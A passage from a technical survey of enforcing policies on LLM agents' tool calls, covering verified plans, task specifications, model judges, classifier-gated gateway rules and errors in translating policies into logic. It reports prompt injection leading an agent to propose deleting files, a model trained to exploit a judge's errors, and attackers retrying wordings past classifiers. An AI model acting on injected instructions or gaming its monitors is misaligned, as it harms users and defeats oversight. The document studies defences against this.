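- **Progress.** The agent must be able to reach every state under some values, and the guards that leave a state must cover every case: Σ(*s*) ⇒ *g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ. If the guards were `hrs < 24` and `hrs > 24`, a booking exactly 24 hours old would leave the agent stuck, and Dafny would reject the plan.
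- **Policy.** Every possible run must satisfy every policy rule.

A plan can pass these checks without doing what the customer asked. For example, a plan that goes straight to `NOT_PERMITTED` makes no bad call, never gets stuck and breaks no safety rule. Whether a plan is useful still depends mostly on the model that wrote it.

### How Dafny rejects the cancellation plan

Policy rules concern the order of calls, which the plan's variables don't record. For the proof only, Soteria adds a step counter and a log for each tool that a rule mentions. Each log entry holds the step number, the arguments and the result. (For rules on data flow it adds the provenance tags.) Let *C* be the log of cancellations and *F* the log of flown checks. The flown rule becomes an assertion that must hold at every terminal state:

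∀*i* < |*C*|. ∃*j* < |*F*|. *F*[*j*].step < *C*[*i*].step ∧ *F*[*j*].id = *C*[*i*].id ∧ *F*[*j*].result = true

Here *i* and *j* count from zero, and |*C*| is the number of entries in *C*. Dafny has two terminal states to consider.

1. At `NOT_PERMITTED`, the agent has cancelled nothing, so *C* is empty and the assertion holds.
2. At `DONE`, *C* has one entry, from `DO_CANCEL`.
3. The assertion therefore requires an entry in *F*. No state on the way calls `no_flown`, so *F* is empty and no *j* exists.
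4. Dafny reports an error at `DONE`, and Soteria returns the plan to the model with the name of the rule it breaks.

No tool has run at this point, and the repair costs only another attempt at the plan.

Just inserting the missing call would not be enough. If the plan called `no_flown` and then went on regardless, *F* would have an entry, but its result could be "false", and Dafny would reject the plan again. The plan has to branch on the result:

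```
CHECK_FLOWN:   ok = no_flown(rid)    -> FLOWN_RESULT
FLOWN_RESULT:  if ok                 -> CHECK_AGE
               otherwise             -> NOT_PERMITTED
```

With these states after `LOOKUP`, `ok` is true whenever the agent reaches `DO_CANCEL`, and the assertion holds. Testing the plan on a few unflown reservations would not have revealed the missing branch.

Long plans give a model more chances to make such mistakes, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling and refunding. A larger plan calls a sub-plan as if it were a tool, and Dafny uses only the sub-plan's contract. With the library, 65 of 68 plans passed within the eight allowed retries, compared with 38 of 60 without it. However, the proof of the larger plan doesn't include the calls inside a sub-plan. If cancelling and refunding are separate sub-plans, proving a rule that connects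 them seems to depend on what their contracts mention.

### Running a verified plan

The agent carrying out the plan is still a language model and may depart from the plan. The plan may also have gaps, because Soteria uses its best partly verified plan when retries run out. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini, agents with verified plans but no monitor still broke a rule in a fifth of the airline tasks. Soteria therefore keeps a monitor that checks each proposed call against the actual trace.

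At this stage, the plan mainly serves to show the agent how to proceed after a block. Soteria presents it as a worklist, a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. If `hours_since_booking` returns 26, the cancellation branch disappears and only the refusal remains. If the monitor blocks a cancellation because the flown check is missing, the agent receives the reason and the remaining steps, which include the check. For a partly verified plan, the agent also gets a warning about each rule that Dafny could not confirm. If the worklist offers no alternative, the agent has to decide for itself what to do next.

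In this guided mode, the agent may leave the plan whenever the monitor finds no violation. He and colleagues give the example of a customer who also asks about reservation RES456 during a cancellation. The agent can look it up, although the plan has no such step. Soteria's strict mode would block the lookup because it permits only the calls the plan allows in the current state. Strict mode accepts only fully verified plans, and He and colleagues suggest it for high-stakes work.

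The two modes give different assurances about dead ends. In guided mode, the monitor still stops forbidden calls, but the proof of progress covers only runs that follow the plan. An agent that leaves the plan to change only the shirt could reach the same dead end as before. Strict mode keeps the agent on the verified plan, but it also rejects harmless requests that the plan doesn't include.

### Reading a file back after writing it

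Plans are most clearly better than monitors at rules that require a later step. One of the rules that He and colleagues wrote for Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and programming tasks, says that an agent must read a file back after writing it:

∀*w* : write_file. ∃*r* : read_file. *w* ≺ *r* ∧ *r*.path = *w*.path

This is a liveness property because the agent can always do the reading later. In one run, an unguarded Gemini 3 Flash agent retrieved a list of experiments, wrote the best one to a file and finished without doing the reading. A monitor could have reported the omission but could not have done the reading for the agent.

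A verifier can reject the same behaviour in advance. Soteria's plans contain no cycles, so every run of a plan reaches a terminal state after a limited number of steps. "Eventually" then means "before the end of the plan", and Dafny can test it at the terminal states, just as it tests the flown rule. The plan "list the experiments, write the file, finish" fails because the log contains a write and no later read. The plan passes if it reads the same file path after the write on every branch, including those that end in a refusal.

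The proof shows only that an agent that follows the plan will do the read. The plan makes the read far more likely, but the agent still has to carry it out. In strict mode, Soteria permits no other call when the read is due and prompts the agent to continue if it stops early, but a crash or a step limit can still end the run first. In guided mode, a check at the end of the task reports the read if it is missing.

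The rule is also probably weaker than its author wants, because an agent that reads back a garbled file and does nothing about it still satisfies the formula.

### A specification for one task

The airline's rules are the same for every customer, so they would let an agent cancel RES124 when the customer asked for RES123, as long as the agent had checked RES124 properly. To catch this mistake, a program needs a specification that comes from the customer's request.

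RefineAct, the system in Batole, Khomh and Rajan (2026), *RefineAct*, derives one automatically. Their example is the instruction to transfer $500 to Alice if the user's balance exceeds $1,000. A first model turns it into a goal in the logic language Prolog, with the recipient, the amount, the threshold and the label `balance_check`. A second model refines the goal into steps that use the available tools:

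| Step | Tool call | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `check_balance` | none | `balance_known(B)` |
| 2 | `transfer_money` to Alice, $500 | `balance_known(B)` | `transfer_complete` |

The first step's postcondition is the second step's precondition, so the steps must happen in order. If the agent proposes the transfer first, the Prolog program finds that `balance_known(B)` has not been established and returns an instruction to check the balance. After each approved step, the program records the postcondition as a fact. The transfer also has a note requiring the user's confirmation. When the agent tries to give its final answer, RefineAct checks that `transfer_complete` is among the recorded facts. If it isn't, RefineAct sends the agent back with suggestions, which gives some protection against omitted steps.

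The example also shows how a derived specification can go wrong. The user required a balance above $1,000, but the steps require only that the balance be known. An agent that finds $600 in the account meets the precondition, and the user's confirmation is then the only safeguard. Prolog doesn't catch the error because it checks the specification's syntax, which is valid here. Batole and colleagues acknowledge that if the translation misses the user's intent, RefineAct still enforces the translation.

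In a test on 144 simulated tasks, the share of runs with a safety failure fell from 77 to 39 percent, and a model's rating of the agents' helpfulness rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. Agents corrected 68 percent of the actions that RefineAct sent back for revision. The rate was 95 percent for software development and 51 percent for smart-home devices and robots, where the state of the world is harder to describe in logic. Some of the overall gain may come from o1, the stronger model that wrote the steps, rather than from the checking, because the unguarded agent had no such help. RefineAct also lets the agent go ahead with its last proposed action after three failed attempts at a revision, unless that action is the final answer.

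Meijer describes another way a task's specification can fall short. A user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the natural postcondition is that neither file exists afterwards. A plan that deletes `*.txt` satisfies this postcondition but also deletes every other text file in the folder. The specification needs a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. Meijer adds one to the deletion tool's contract, requiring that files that don't match the deletion pattern remain untouched. The task's postcondition needs one too, because deleting `*.txt` satisfies both the tool's contract and the original postcondition.

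Task specifications can work very well when the task has a clear structure. Zhang and colleagues had a model turn a user's project brief into a graph of steps and prerequisites, and updated the graph only when a receipt proved that a step had run. They then compared different ways of giving an agent this kind of information. Without step-by-step reasoning, a large Qwen3 model handled 38 percent of projects perfectly from the conversation alone, 55 percent with an accurate checklist, 84 percent with an explicit instruction at each turn, and 98 percent when a gate also refused violations. In one project, the agent ordered an insurance certificate a second time, although its checklist marked that step as done.

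On another benchmark, the agent had to recognise from free text when to act. A smaller model did worse with a gate than with the conversation alone. The gate enforced a model's judgement of the text, and that judgement was often wrong.

Rules for a whole domain seem better suited to hard limits, because people can review them once and use them for thousands of requests. A specification for one task contains details that the domain's rules can't, but usually nobody reads it before the agent starts. Using it as guidance, or as a reason to ask the user, is probably safer than enforcing it as a hard limit, unless the request is as regular as a list of steps.

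### What the proofs assume

Soteria's proofs assume that the tools' contracts are true. If `hours_since_booking` returned days, a booking made three weeks ago would have an age of 21, and the verified plan would cancel it. When a plan asks a model for a judgement, such as choosing a flight, it can state a condition on the answer, for instance that the flight has enough seats. Dafny also assumes this condition, but Soteria tests it when the answer arrives. If the test fails, Soteria asks the model again a limited number of times before halting.

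Dafny may also fail to reach an answer. The underlying solver handles only some kinds of formula, and He and colleagues stop it after 10 seconds per state. A correct plan can therefore remain unverified. Soteria also rejects plans with loops, although its language has a construct for repeating an action on each item in a list.

The hardest assumption to meet in customer service is that the plan covers the whole task. Customers change their minds and mention things late, so Soteria makes a new plan at every turn of the conversation, which takes more computation. If the customer asks for a new lamp only after the agent has changed the shirt, planning can't help unless an earlier plan included the policy's required reminder for the customer to confirm that the list of items is complete. The logs in the proof also start empty for each plan, so a plan made after the customer's second message seems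 to need its own flown check, even if the agent ran one after the first. For the same reason, a duty left over from an earlier plan would appear only in the monitor's record.

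## Plain-language rules judged by a model

All the approaches so far require a person or a model to translate a rule into logic before the agent acts. The alternative is to leave the rule in ordinary language and have a second model judge whether each proposed call follows it.

### What permissions leave open

In an example from Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, a user asks an agent to summarise a calendar, and the agent proposes to send an email. The agent may have permission to send email, and every argument may be valid. The call is wrong only because this user didn't ask for it. A permission applies to every request the agent handles, so a rule that banned this email would also ban emails that other users want. Data-flow labels could stop the email if untrusted text had prompted it, but not if the agent misunderstood the user. A specification for the single task could also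 stop it, but a model would have to write one for each request, and RefineAct lost the condition about the $1,000 balance when it wrote one. A judge can compare the call with the request directly.

Other requirements have no agreed formal reading. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service that translates written policies into Dogwood, the language for rules over history. One of its sample rules tells a bank's agents always to act in the customer's best financial interest. If a customer wants to move savings into a current account to repay a loan early, two honest advisers could disagree about whether this is wise, because it depends on the interest rates, the repayment penalty and how soon the customer will need the money. An engineer could formalize the rule as "never move money to an account that pays less interest", but that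 formula would block the transfer even if repaying the loan was the right decision.

The AWS service sets aside rules that it can't translate, because a bad translation could pass every syntax check and enforce the wrong thing. AWS gives four reasons for setting a rule aside:

| Example | Why AgentCore can't enforce it |
|---|---|
| Act in the customer's best financial interest. | The rule states no condition on any action, argument or user. |
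| Redact Social Security numbers before storing a note. | The engine allows or denies calls but doesn't change them. |
| Deny wire transfers on weekends and bank holidays. | Dogwood has no weekdays and no holiday calendar. |
| Allow ten transfers a day across all of a customer's sessions. | The engine sees one session at a time. |

Only the first rule is hard to formalise. The others have exact meanings, and a different program could enforce them. AWS recommends putting the first rule in the agent's instructions, evaluations and training, which means individual calls aren't checked against it.

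A person could make that check, but people don't check well when they have many to do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic as reporting that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of the permission prompts they see. Many of those approvals are surely correct, but such a high rate is consistent with AWS's warning about tired reviewers.

### Google's semantic governance policies

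In November 2026, Google offered a judge of this kind in preview. A company writes its rules, which Google calls constraints, in plain English and applies each one to a single tool or to all of an agent's tools. Google doesn't translate them into a policy language. The check runs as follows:

1. The agent sends the conversation to its model, which replies with a proposed tool call.
2. Google's Agent Gateway intercepts the reply before it reaches the agent and looks up the constraints for that agent.
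3. A judging model receives the proposed call, the constraints, the user's current prompt, the chat history and the list of available tools.
4. The judge decides whether the call fits what the user asked for and whether it complies with the constraints. The call must pass both checks.
5. If it passes, the reply reaches the agent unchanged. If it fails, the policy engine replaces the reply with a denial message, so the agent never receives the call.

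The check against the user's request works even if the company has written no constraints. It is on by default, and Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* explains how to turn it off. A denial includes the judge's reasons, which the agent can pass on to the user, unless the company substitutes its own message. The engine logs each verdict with its reasons. In dry-run mode it logs verdicts without blocking anything, so a company can test a constraint on real traffic.

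AgentCore checks a call on its way to the tool, whereas Google checks it on its way from the model to the agent. Google's check should therefore also cover tools that the agent runs on its own machine. It doesn't cover calls that the agent's code makes without using the model, and the engine can't check replies that the model streams word by word.

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent. The agent's one constraint is that quarterly results may go only to company addresses until the earnings release. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. When a hidden instruction in a planning document leads the agent to propose deleting a folder of drafts, the judge denies the deletion because the user didn't ask for it.

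A Cedar rule could check the email addresses in this example just as well. The judge is useful for recognising unreleased results in the text of an email and for detecting that nobody asked for the deletion. It also has to be told when the earnings release is, and Google advises companies to put such facts in the agent's instructions.

The judge relies on the conversation, which can be a serious weakness. In another example from Google Cloud, a constraint forbids marketing campaigns without explicit approval from a manager. The judge first denies a campaign because the conversation mentions no approval. The user then writes that a vice-president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign. Google presents this as correct behaviour, but the only evidence of approval is the user's word. A Dogwood rule could instead require a response from an approval tool. An airline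 that used Google's version for refunds would be relying on customers not to lie about having a supervisor's approval.

Google also advises against words such as "reasonable" and "too expensive" because models handle specific numbers better. This weakens part of the case for a judge, because the rules that are hardest to formalise are also the ones Google expects a judge to apply badly. A judge is probably most useful for rules that people apply consistently but an ordinary program can't, such as a ban on emailing unreleased results.

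### Varying verdicts and missing proofs

Google warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. *Parallax* (2026), which describes another system for checking agents' actions, reports the same problem. In its strictest configuration, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. A classifier trained on prompt-injection text caused 14 of these blocks. A language model caused the other four, and those might not recur in another run. If the judge refuses a customer's refund, the customer may therefore get it by asking again.

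A solver cannot compare two plain-language constraints. Google recommends "disallow" over "try to avoid" because phrasing affects the judge's decisions, but a company can learn the effect of a new wording only by testing it on examples. Google also advises against contradictory constraints, such as two different dollar limits. If the rules were written in Cedar, a solver would find such contradictions.

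### How often judges are wrong

A judge can miss a violation or flag a harmless call. Recall is the share of real violations it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real violations. In Claude Code's Auto Mode, a model approves commands in place of the user. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's own finding that this model missed 17 percent of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its task.

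*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) reports the most detailed test. Beno's company is building a policy engine for coding agents. Beno tested 24 models, mostly decision models, on 2,643 synthetic tool calls. Decision models return a probability for each rule and write no text, and ordinary code then turns the probabilities into a decision. One of the better models, Jev 1.14, caught 89 percent of hazards when each rule was a one-sentence definition. Its false-positive rate was 2.5 percent per rule, and the engine checks 23 such rules on every call. If the errors were independent, 1 − 0.975²³, or about 44 percent, of harmless calls would trigger at least one false alarm. The measured figure was 31 percent, presumably because false alarms tend to occur on the same calls.

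Adding examples and counterexamples to each rule raised Jev's recall to 98 percent and cut interruptions to 5 percent of harmless calls. On 16 new scenarios, recall was 96 percent and the interruption rate was 7 percent. Three strong models did about as well when the same boundaries were written as ordinary paragraphs, so the gain came mainly from stating where each rule stops. However, models wrote and labelled all the test cases, and the models that wrote the examples had the same rulebook as the labellers. A company whose staff disagree about the boundaries should expect worse results.

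*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for a model judge. Its flight-booking agent had 20 policies. A program could check 16 of them directly, and a model judged the other four. Two human annotators agreed almost perfectly on 208 cases, but the judge matched them on only 40 percent of those cases.

| Policy | Share of the judge's flags that were real violations |
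|---|---|
| Mention premium options | 65% |
| Don't disclose internal prices | 18% |
| Suggest a round trip where appropriate | 12% |
| Get explicit confirmation before changing a booking | 0% |

The annotators, who also wrote the study, had no trouble with these questions, so vague policies don't explain the judge's failure. The confirmation policy is also close to the airline's requirement of an explicit "yes". Mishra and colleagues trained a second model to provoke violations, and with one training method it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Flags for missing confirmation rose from 133 to 302 during training, and a deterministic check confirmed none of them. An error rate from ordinary traffic may therefore understate how often the judge errs when another model or an attacker is optimising against it.

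A single judge's accuracy can vary greatly from rule to rule. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge of agents with long-term memory caught 61 of 62 confidentiality violations but raised 95 false alarms. For authorization violations, it caught 55 of 64 and raised 26 false alarms. Judges of finished runs can be more accurate. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports that 89 percent of 150 manually checked verdicts on agents' procedures were right.

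A company should therefore measure accuracy separately for each of its rules. Google's dry-run mode helps, but reviewing only the denials reveals false alarms and not misses, so someone also has to read a sample of the calls the judge allowed.

### Evidence the judge doesn't have

Some errors come mostly from missing information rather than the judge's lack of skill. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs `make clean && make` to rebuild a program. This command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show. A judge that reads only the command has to give the same verdict in both cases.

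Their system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace without network access and gives the judge a short report of what happened. If the judge rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. On 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, Caper allowed harm in 7.8 percent, compared with at least 35.3 percent for each of six existing systems. It blocked 1 percent of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. One of the six systems, Auto Mode, used the same judging model in this test, so the evidence given to the judge seems to matter more than the model. Caper's approach doesn't work for actions that can't be tried and then undone, such as an airline's refund to a customer's bank account.

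Knowing the rules also isn't enough without the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on 300 risky cases without giving them the facts about people and files that decided each case. The agents broke the rules in 286 cases, and in 122 when the prompt included the company's general rules but not those facts. The test covered only agents, but a judge that reads the same conversation lacks the same facts.

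### Formal rules that call a classifier

Mixed designs use a model only for the part of a rule that needs one. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that rules at the gateway could use the results of Guardrails, a set of classifiers that detect prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information. An airline could use one to keep Social Security numbers out of complaints:

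```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"FileComplaint",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"airline"
)
when {
  BedrockGuardrails::SensitiveInformation(
    ["US_SOCIAL_SECURITY_NUMBER"],
    [context.input.complaintText]
  ).maxConfidenceScore()
   .greaterThanOrEqual(decimal("0.2"))
};
```

The classifier returns a confidence score, and the gateway denies the call if the score is at least 0.2, the default that AWS's translation service uses for this check. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms and more misses. In another example, AWS combines a running total, a check for account numbers and a list of blocked users in one `permit`, which applies only if all three conditions hold.

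Suppose the airline permits any refund up to $50, and refunds up to $500 if a classifier finds that the customer's letter describes a medical emergency. Let *g* be the classifier's answer:

allow = amount ≤ 50 ∨ (amount ≤ 500 ∧ *g*)

A solver can treat *g* as an unknown that may be true or false:

- If *g* is true, the rule allows refunds up to $500. A refund above $500 therefore never passes, even if an attacker writes the letter.
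- If *g* is false, the rule still allows refunds up to $50. A refund of that size always passes, even if the classifier is wrong.
- Between $50 and $500, the decision depends entirely on the classifier.

A proof that a call can never run, or that it can always run, is still valid if it holds for every answer the classifier could give. Under the complaint rule, no complaint is certain to pass, because the classifier might flag any of them. The gateway is guaranteed to block every complaint with a score of 0.2 or more, but it could let through one that contains a Social Security number.

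A classifier used as a condition of a `forbid`, like the temporal conditions discussed earlier, can't allow anything that the other rules deny, but one used as an exception to a `forbid` can let a call through by mistake.

*Jev-Guard* (2026) compared two judges, each combined with the same explicit rules about scope. Neither combination allowed a violation of the policies tested, but agents finished 57 of 64 normal tasks with one judge and 51 with the other. This is consistent with the explicit rules setting the outer limit while the judge determines how much useful work gets through, although the attacks may have been easy for both judges.

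Guarantees about order are weaker when they depend on a model's labels. The airline could require a classifier to have labelled an earlier customer message as consent to the cancellation before the agent can proceed. A monitor can enforce this rule exactly, but that guarantees only that the label came before the cancellation, not that the customer agreed to it. Ray's theorem on enforceable policies avoids this problem only by assuming that such labels are correct. A wrong label also stays in the history and can permit later calls.

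Identical requests get identical answers only if the classifier is deterministic and nobody updates it. To explain a past decision, an auditor needs the score the classifier gave at the time, so the gateway has to log it.

When a model judges the property people care about, the property has an error rate instead of a proof. If a classifier misses 2 percent of forbidden texts, an attacker who can try 50 independent wordings has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent, chance of getting at least one through. A formal rule can limit the number of attempts. If the gateway blocks further complaints after three refusals, the attacker's chance falls to about 6 percent per session, but an attacker who can start new sessions gets more attempts.

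## Does the formal rule say what people meant?

A gateway applies a formal rule the same way every time, so its verdicts don't vary as a model judge's do. But if the rule is wrong, the gateway repeats the mistake every time. The rule can be wrong because the written policy omits or misstates what people want, or because the translation into logic changes the policy's meaning. Either mistake does lasting damage only if nobody notices it. The two mistakes need different remedies, because even a perfect translation doesn't correct errors in the policy itself.

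### When the policy itself is wrong

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, distinguish the specified policy, which the documents give the agent, from the required policy, which the organisation actually needs. Each policy answers "permit" or "deny" for a situation σ and a proposed call *a*. A policy gap is the set of cases in which the answers differ:

Gap = {(σ, *a*) : specified(σ, *a*) ≠ required(σ, *a*)}

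An agent that follows the written policy in such a case is, in their phrase, "compliant but wrong". A monitor based on the same document makes this worse by also stopping agents that would have done the right thing.

They found three kinds of gap in the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench:

| Kind of gap | Written policy | Required policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | Insurance gives a refund if the customer cancels for health or weather reasons. | Insurance also covers other legitimate unforeseen circumstances. |
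| Missing exception | A customer may exchange an item for a different option of the same product. | A customer with a defective item may also get an identical one. |
| False dependency | The agent may offer a certificate if the customer complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel. | The agent may offer it whether or not the customer changes anything. |

These gaps come from errors in the benchmark, where the answer key contradicts the policy text. Choi and colleagues treated the key as the required policy instead of correcting it, which is the usual repair. They looked at tasks that four strong models consistently failed, wrote a clarification for each gap, and made three variants of each affected task: a simpler one, one with different details and a harder one. This produced 21 airline tasks and 9 retail tasks.

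PolicyBank, their proposed remedy, is a memory with an entry for each thing a tool can do, such as cancelling with insurance. After each test task, a second model reads the trace and a developer's feedback, then adds or revises an entry. With Gemini 3 Pro on the airline gap tasks, the results were:

| What the agent had | Success rate | Success in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 1% | 0% |
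| PolicyBank with pass/fail feedback | 31% | 0% |
| PolicyBank with explanations as well | 74% | 48% |
| The researchers' clarifications | 90% | 87% |

The same model solved 66 percent of the original airline tasks with only the written policy, so it could generally handle this kind of work. Pass/fail feedback helped much less than an explanation because it doesn't show which clause is wrong. But explanations could also lead to overcorrection. After one explanation, PolicyBank broadened the insurance entry so far that the agent allowed a cancellation it should have refused. A later correction narrowed the entry.

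The 1 percent figure partly reflects the choice of tasks, since the researchers started from ones that models kept failing. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 30 percent of the same tasks without help, presumably by reading the policy loosely. A monitor that enforced the policy as written would have blocked some of those successes.

The answer key may not match what an airline would want either. In one task, a customer cancels an insured flight because of a "change of plans", and the key allows it. A real airline might well prefer its written rule, and only the airline can decide whether the rule or the key is right. The overly loose insurance formula from He and colleagues, which accepts any insured reservation, gives the same result as the answer key here.

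### When the translation changes the meaning

A translation can be well formed and still wrong. For example, a model might translate the flown rule as "always, if the agent cancels a reservation, then eventually a flown check on it returns true". This formula parses and names the right tools, but it lets the agent cancel first and check afterwards.

Evaluations therefore need to measure whether a rule is well formed separately from whether it means what people intended. The survey by Dantas and colleagues describes model-written translations as high in syntactic validity but low in semantic correctness. Its estimate that only a quarter to a third are correct comes from one planning benchmark. The survey also gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, so further studies are likely to change the figures substantially.

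Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, provide newer measurements for the temporal and spatial logics used with robots:

| Translator | Target | Wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with 20 examples in the prompt | Signal Temporal Logic, which adds time intervals | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 with 20 examples in the prompt | Linear Temporal Logic | 50–65%, depending on difficulty |
| LLaMA 3 8B, trained for the task | SpaTiaL, a spatial logic | about 15% |

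T5, a small older model, got only about 2 percent wrong after training on temporal logic, so some of GPT-5.2's errors probably come from not knowing the benchmark's conventions. The benchmark also pairs 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas, which no translator could get entirely right. The 48 percent figure therefore probably overstates how often GPT-5.2 misunderstood an instruction. The trained LLaMA model's error rate rose from 4 percent on the easiest instructions to 31 percent on the hardest, and an airline clause with several exceptions is probably closer to the hard end.

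### What AWS's 99 percent measures

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for its Automated Reasoning checks. This service checks a chatbot's answers and not an agent's tool calls, but it also starts by translating a written policy into logic. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

1. A model splits the policy into passages, translates each into variables and logical rules, and combines the results.
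2. People can review and correct the rules.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, several models separately translate the exchange into a premise *P* and a conclusion *C*.
4. A solver checks whether *C* follows from *P* and the policy's rules. If it does, the service marks the answer as valid.

If the chatbot tells a passenger "You didn't travel because your flight was six hours late, so you can have a refund", *P* contains the delay and the fact that the passenger didn't travel, and *C* is that the passenger is eligible for a refund.

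The 99 percent figure in the study is for soundness, which An and colleagues define as 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each:

| | Marked valid | Not marked valid |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was valid | 169 | 962 |
| The answer was not valid | 10 | 548 |

Soundness is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4 percent, but a service that never approved anything would score 100 percent. This service approved 14.9 percent of the valid answers, and 42.4 percent of its decisions were correct. Its approvals were correct 94.4 percent of the time.

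An and colleagues argue that a wrong approval costs a bank or an airline much more than an unnecessary referral to a person. That seems fair, but AWS's phrase "verification accuracy" suggests a different measure. The figure also doesn't measure the share of policy rules that the service translated correctly.

A smaller test measured the effect of reviewing the rules. It used Ryanair's refund policy and 62 test items, 44 of them valid. With unreviewed rules, the service approved 11 valid answers and 2 wrong ones. After several person-hours of review, it approved 20 valid answers and no wrong ones. About a third of the test items were not used in the review. The reviewers also had to settle questions that the policy leaves open, such as whether a passenger can get a refund after taking a flight that left five hours late.

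### Comparing several translations

An airline can compare translations of its own rules in the same way. Suppose two models translate the insurance clause differently:

- allowed = insured
- allowed = insured ∧ (health ∨ weather)

A solver can search for a case where the formulas give different results, such as an insured customer who cancels because of a change of plans. The airline's staff can then decide what should happen to this customer without reading either formula.

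In the AWS test, requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. To reduce disagreements, the service can now rewrite its descriptions of variables so that ambiguous translations are less common, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). This helps only if the new descriptions match what the company meant.

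A translation is more likely to be correct when repeated attempts agree, but it is still often wrong. In the Signal Temporal Logic test, GPT-5.2's translations were wrong 37.5 percent of the time when repeated attempts agreed, compared with 78 percent when they disagreed. One model can repeat the same misreading across attempts. Using different models, as AWS does, should help somewhat.

Another check is to translate a statement into logic and back. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into a formula, translate the formula back into English, translate that English into a second formula, and use a solver to compare the two formulas. If the formulas differ, the method tries to find and repair the step that caused the error. However, a mistake in the first translation can go undetected. If the first formula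 omits the reason for cancelling, the English version becomes "insured customers may cancel", which leads back to the same wrong formula. Someone also has to compare the new English sentence with the original clause.

### Declining to translate

SCP-NL2TL combines both kinds of evidence into a suspicion score between 0 and 1 for each formula. Half of the score depends on a model's judgement of how well a back-translation matches the original instruction. The other half depends on how many of five repeated translations are equivalent. SCP-NL2TL withholds any translation whose score is above a threshold.

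The threshold comes from *n* examples with known correct translations. If *E* of the examples would be both accepted and wrong, the threshold must satisfy

(*E* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the tolerated risk. With 600 examples and a risk of 10 percent, *E* can be at most 59. The method chooses the highest threshold that meets this condition, so that it accepts as many translations as possible.

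At that risk level, SCP-NL2TL accepted 34.7 percent of GPT-5.2's Signal Temporal Logic translations and 88.9 percent of the trained model's spatial ones. It accepted none of the Linear Temporal Logic translations, because no threshold met the condition.

The 10 percent limit applies to all instructions, including those for which SCP-NL2TL returns nothing. If SCP-NL2TL accepts 34.7 percent of instructions, and 10 percent of all instructions produce a wrong formula that it accepts, then about 29 percent of the accepted formulas are wrong, which is far too many for rules about refunds.

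The guarantee also requires new instructions to resemble the examples. SCP-NL2TL screens out unusual instructions before translating them, but it can't detect every difference. An airline with a few dozen rules would have to take hundreds of labelled examples from elsewhere, and these might not resemble its policy.

### Choosing the safer reading

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, accept that the translation may not match the statement exactly and try to control the direction of the error. A rule that a gateway enforces should permit only what the statement permits. Such a rule may block some legitimate calls, but it lets no forbidden ones through.

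Their method starts with several candidate formulas, which a solver sorts by strictness. For the insurance clause, the candidates might be:

1. insured ∧ health
2. insured ∧ (health ∨ weather)
3. insured

A model first confirms that the policy permits everything the strictest formula permits. It then considers only the cases the next formula adds. Formula 2 adds insured customers who cancel because of weather rather than health. The policy allows this, so the search continues. Formula 3 adds insured customers who cancel for any other reason. The policy doesn't allow this, so the search stops and the airline enforces formula 2.

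A forbidden cancellation can get through only if the model gives a wrong "yes", since a wrong "no" just leaves the rule stricter than necessary. Acar and Goldweber prove that the chosen formula is safe in this sense whenever the model gives no wrong "yes", however poor the candidates are.

In tests on AWS security requirements, the method never chose an unsafe formula in the 20 cases that experts judged. Choosing the most common translation gave an unsafe formula in 25 percent of those cases. Asking the same model about each whole formula, without the step-by-step comparison, also gave an unsafe formula in 25 percent, and it rejected every candidate in another 30 percent. The step-by-step comparison therefore seems to account for much of the improvement. On 152 further requirements, people inspected the choices that a model flagged as suspicious and confirmed that three were unsafe. The model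 may have missed others.

A second search works in the opposite direction and finds the strictest candidates that the statement definitely implies. The cases that fall between the results of the two searches remain undecided. The method describes these cases in a formula, which the airline can turn into a question for its staff.

The method takes the written statement as its standard. If PolicyBank's answer key is right about insurance, formula 2 wrongly turns customers away.

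### Example traces and past calls

Most people find it easier to judge an example than a formula. For the flown rule, a short set of traces covers many likely mistakes:

| Trace | Right verdict | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The check on RES123 returns "true", then the agent cancels RES123. | accept | The rule blocks correct behaviour. |
| The agent cancels RES123 without a check. | reject | The rule never takes effect. |
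| The agent cancels RES123, then runs the check. | reject | The rule ignores the order. |
| The check on RES456 returns "true", then the agent cancels RES123. | reject | The rule doesn't compare reservations. |
| The check on RES123 returns "false", then the agent cancels RES123. | reject | The rule ignores the result. |
| The agent only answers a question about baggage. | accept | The rule requires a check in every session. |

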